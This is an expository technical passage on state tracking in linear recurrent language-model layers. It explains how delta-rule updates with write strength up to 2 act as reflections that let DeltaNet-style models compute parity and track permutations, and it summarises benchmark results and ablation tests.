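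The measured gains are large on needle tests. With 1.3 billion parameters, Q-Delta averaged 90.0% over nine single-needle tests, compared with 83.5% for Gated DeltaNet. On the hardest needle at 4K tokens, Q-Delta scored 48.0% and Gated DeltaNet scored 21.4%. However, scores on this last test vary widely between studies. A Gated DeltaNet of the same size, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained on more text, scored higher than both models.

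On six real recall tasks with 340-million-parameter models, Q-Delta scored higher on three and lower on three. It was better at extracting facts from web pages (31.6% against 29.1%) but answered fewer SQuAD questions about a passage correctly (52.3% against 56.0%). Its average across the six tasks was 34.4%, against 34.2%.

### Answers that no token wrote

State tracking is a stronger challenge to the associative-memory view. It means maintaining a variable that each input transforms, such as the position of a chess piece after a series of moves. The simplest case is parity, where the variable is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

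With a unit key, the transition matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$ multiplies content along $k$ by $1 - \beta$, which is never negative in the usual DeltaNet because $\beta$ stays below 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, doubled the range of $\beta$. At $\beta = 2$, the matrix is a reflection, which turns $k$ into $-k$:

$$(I - 2kk^\top)\,k = k - 2k\,(k^\top k) = -k .$$

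Suppose that an opening token writes a vector $u$ under $k$. Every later 1 has the key $k$, the value zero and $\beta = 2$, while every 0 has $\beta = 0$ and changes nothing. After $n$ ones, the state is

$$S = u k^\top (I - 2kk^\top)^n = (-1)^n\, u k^\top .$$

A query equal to $k$ returns $u$ if the number of 1s, $n$, is even and $-u$ if it is odd, and RMSNorm preserves the sign. No token wrote this parity as a value, because the opening token wrote $u$ before any 1s appeared and each 1 wrote the value zero.

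A write with $\beta = 2$ does not store a new value $v$. It changes the readout from $r$ to $2v - r$, which is just as far from $v$ on the opposite side. Repeating the write returns the readout to $r$.

With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, identical 1s move the readout steadily towards a fixed value. In finite precision, the readout eventually stops changing, whereas parity keeps alternating. Grazzi and colleagues extend this argument to any fixed number of layers. They prove that a linear recurrent model with finite precision can solve parity for inputs of any length only if some transition matrix has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it preserves; a non-real eigenvalue indicates a rotation.) A layer could instead count the 1s by addition, but the count would grow without limit, and later layers would have to compute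 whether it was odd.

The models were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Scores are the best of three runs, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Largest negative factor allowed | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba | None | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
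| Mamba | −1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | None | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet | −1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

With negative factors, Mamba and DeltaNet both went from guessing to a perfect score on parity. DeltaNet also nearly solved modular arithmetic, but Mamba did not because its transition matrices are diagonal. Grazzi and colleagues prove that models whose transition matrices are diagonal with real entries cannot count modulo 3. Two different reflections, however, combine to make a rotation. If their keys are 60 degrees apart, the rotation is 120 degrees, and three such rotations return the state to its starting point.

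### Exchanging stored values

A reflection can also exchange two stored values. Suppose that the keys $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$ hold the values $(1,\ 3)$ and $(4,\ -1)$. A token with the key $(1,\ -1)/\sqrt2$, the value zero and $\beta = 2$ swaps the columns of the state:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 4\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ -1 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

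The key $(1,\ 0)$ now returns $(4,\ -1)$, a value that no token wrote under that key. A layer could process "Anna and Ben swap seats" this way without having their current seats available at the word "swap". Expanding the readout exactly into past values would attribute none of it to "swap", even though that word changed the answer.

Sequences of swaps are hard for diagonal matrices because the order of swaps matters, while a product of diagonal matrices is the same in any order. Grazzi and colleagues cite a proof by William Merrill and colleagues (2024) that models with diagonal transitions cannot track arbitrary permutations of five objects, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The proof covers models with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that the same limit holds for transition matrices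 that don't depend on the input.

In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, a one-layer DeltaNet with $\beta$ up to 2 learned to track five objects when each token swapped at most two of them. With $\beta$ up to 1, even a five-layer model generalised only slightly beyond the training length. When a single token could rearrange all five objects, every model failed before reaching 30 tokens.

A layer can handle rearrangements of more objects by applying several reflections per token. In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) let each token make $n_h$ delta-rule updates with different keys. They trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Three objects required two reflections per token, and five objects required four. Four objects required only two, rather than the three suggested by the general theory, because the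 24 arrangements of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube. When $\beta$ was limited to 1, the models failed for every $n_h$, even at the training length.

Siems and colleagues then examined a model that tracked four objects. In one head, both write strengths were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three directions accounted for over 95% of the variation in its keys. We would expect this from a head that represents permutations as rotations in three dimensions.

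RWKV-7 can reverse the sign of stored content even with its ordinary gates. Its transition matrix is $D_t - \kappa_t(a_t \odot \kappa_t)^\top$, so the decay $D_t$ does not weaken the erasure term. If every decay factor is 0.545 and every entry of $a_t$ is close to 1, the matrix multiplies content along $\kappa_t$ by about $0.545 - 1 = -0.455$, which reverses its sign and shrinks it by more than half. Peng and colleagues prove that RWKV-7 can recognise all regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with finitely many states can check. Parity is one of these languages.

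Widening the range of the gate $\beta$ makes less difference in ordinary language modelling. When Grazzi and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter DeltaNets on web text, doubling the range raised accuracy on SQuAD from 28.7% to 33.1% but lowered it on the FDA document-extraction task from 11.8% to 6.6%. It also improved perplexity on long passages of code and mathematics.

### Telling storage and tracking apart

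The expansion of the state into past writes describes both uses. If it starts from a state $S_0$ partway through the text instead of an empty one, it gains a first term:

$$S_t = S_0\,A_1 \cdots A_t + \sum_{j \le t} \beta_j\, v_j k_j^\top A_{j+1} \cdots A_t .$$

When a head tracks a variable, the information is in the product of the transition matrices, and $S_0$ only needs to contain something for them to act on. This differs from key-value storage, where the information is in the values $v_j$ and the transition matrices preserve or erase it.

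One can still describe computing parity as a series of writes to an associative memory. Under the delta rule, each 1 in the input adds the vector $-2S_{t-1}k$ under the key $k$, which switches the stored value between $u$ and $-u$. The state therefore returns a definite value for each key. But the associative-memory view assumes that this value came from a token in the text, and here the layer computed it from the state's own contents.

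Removing one part of the update at a time can show which description fits a head. A researcher would record the keys, values and gates over a stretch of text and recompute the state in two ways:

1. Set all the values $v_j$ to zero and keep the transition matrices. A tracking head should still give the right answer, while a storage head should lose any pair written in that stretch.
2. Keep the write terms $\beta_j v_j k_j^\top$ and replace each transition matrix with its decay gate alone. A tracking head should lose the answer. A storage head should mostly keep it, provided that the keys overlap little and none receives a new value.

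The last condition matters because overwriting also depends on the transition matrix. A storage head could fail both tests if a key receives a new value.

*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) ran a version of the first test on small one-layer models that apply reflections to a state vector and then add a term computed from the token. Trained on 32-token sequences, the models tracked one of five objects perfectly at that length, but their median accuracy fell to 20% at token 512. Models trained without the added term still scored 100% at token 512.

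Howe also set the added write term to zero in models that had already been trained with it. On parity and three permutation tasks, with the fewest reflections that could solve each task, this restored accuracy at token 512 to above 90% in 18 of 20 models. The transition matrices had therefore learned the task, and the writes were lowering accuracy. On counting modulo 3, however, median accuracy was near chance with or without the writes.

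The result comes from a single-author preprint, and in its models, unlike in DeltaNet, the added term does not depend on the reflection's key. Howe also warns against removing writes from language models, which need them to carry content. A language model's head can track by reflection only if its gates allow it. *M²RNN* describes positive eigenvalues as typical of Gated DeltaNet, and a head that keeps $\beta$ below 1 cannot reverse the sign of what it has stored without writing a new value.
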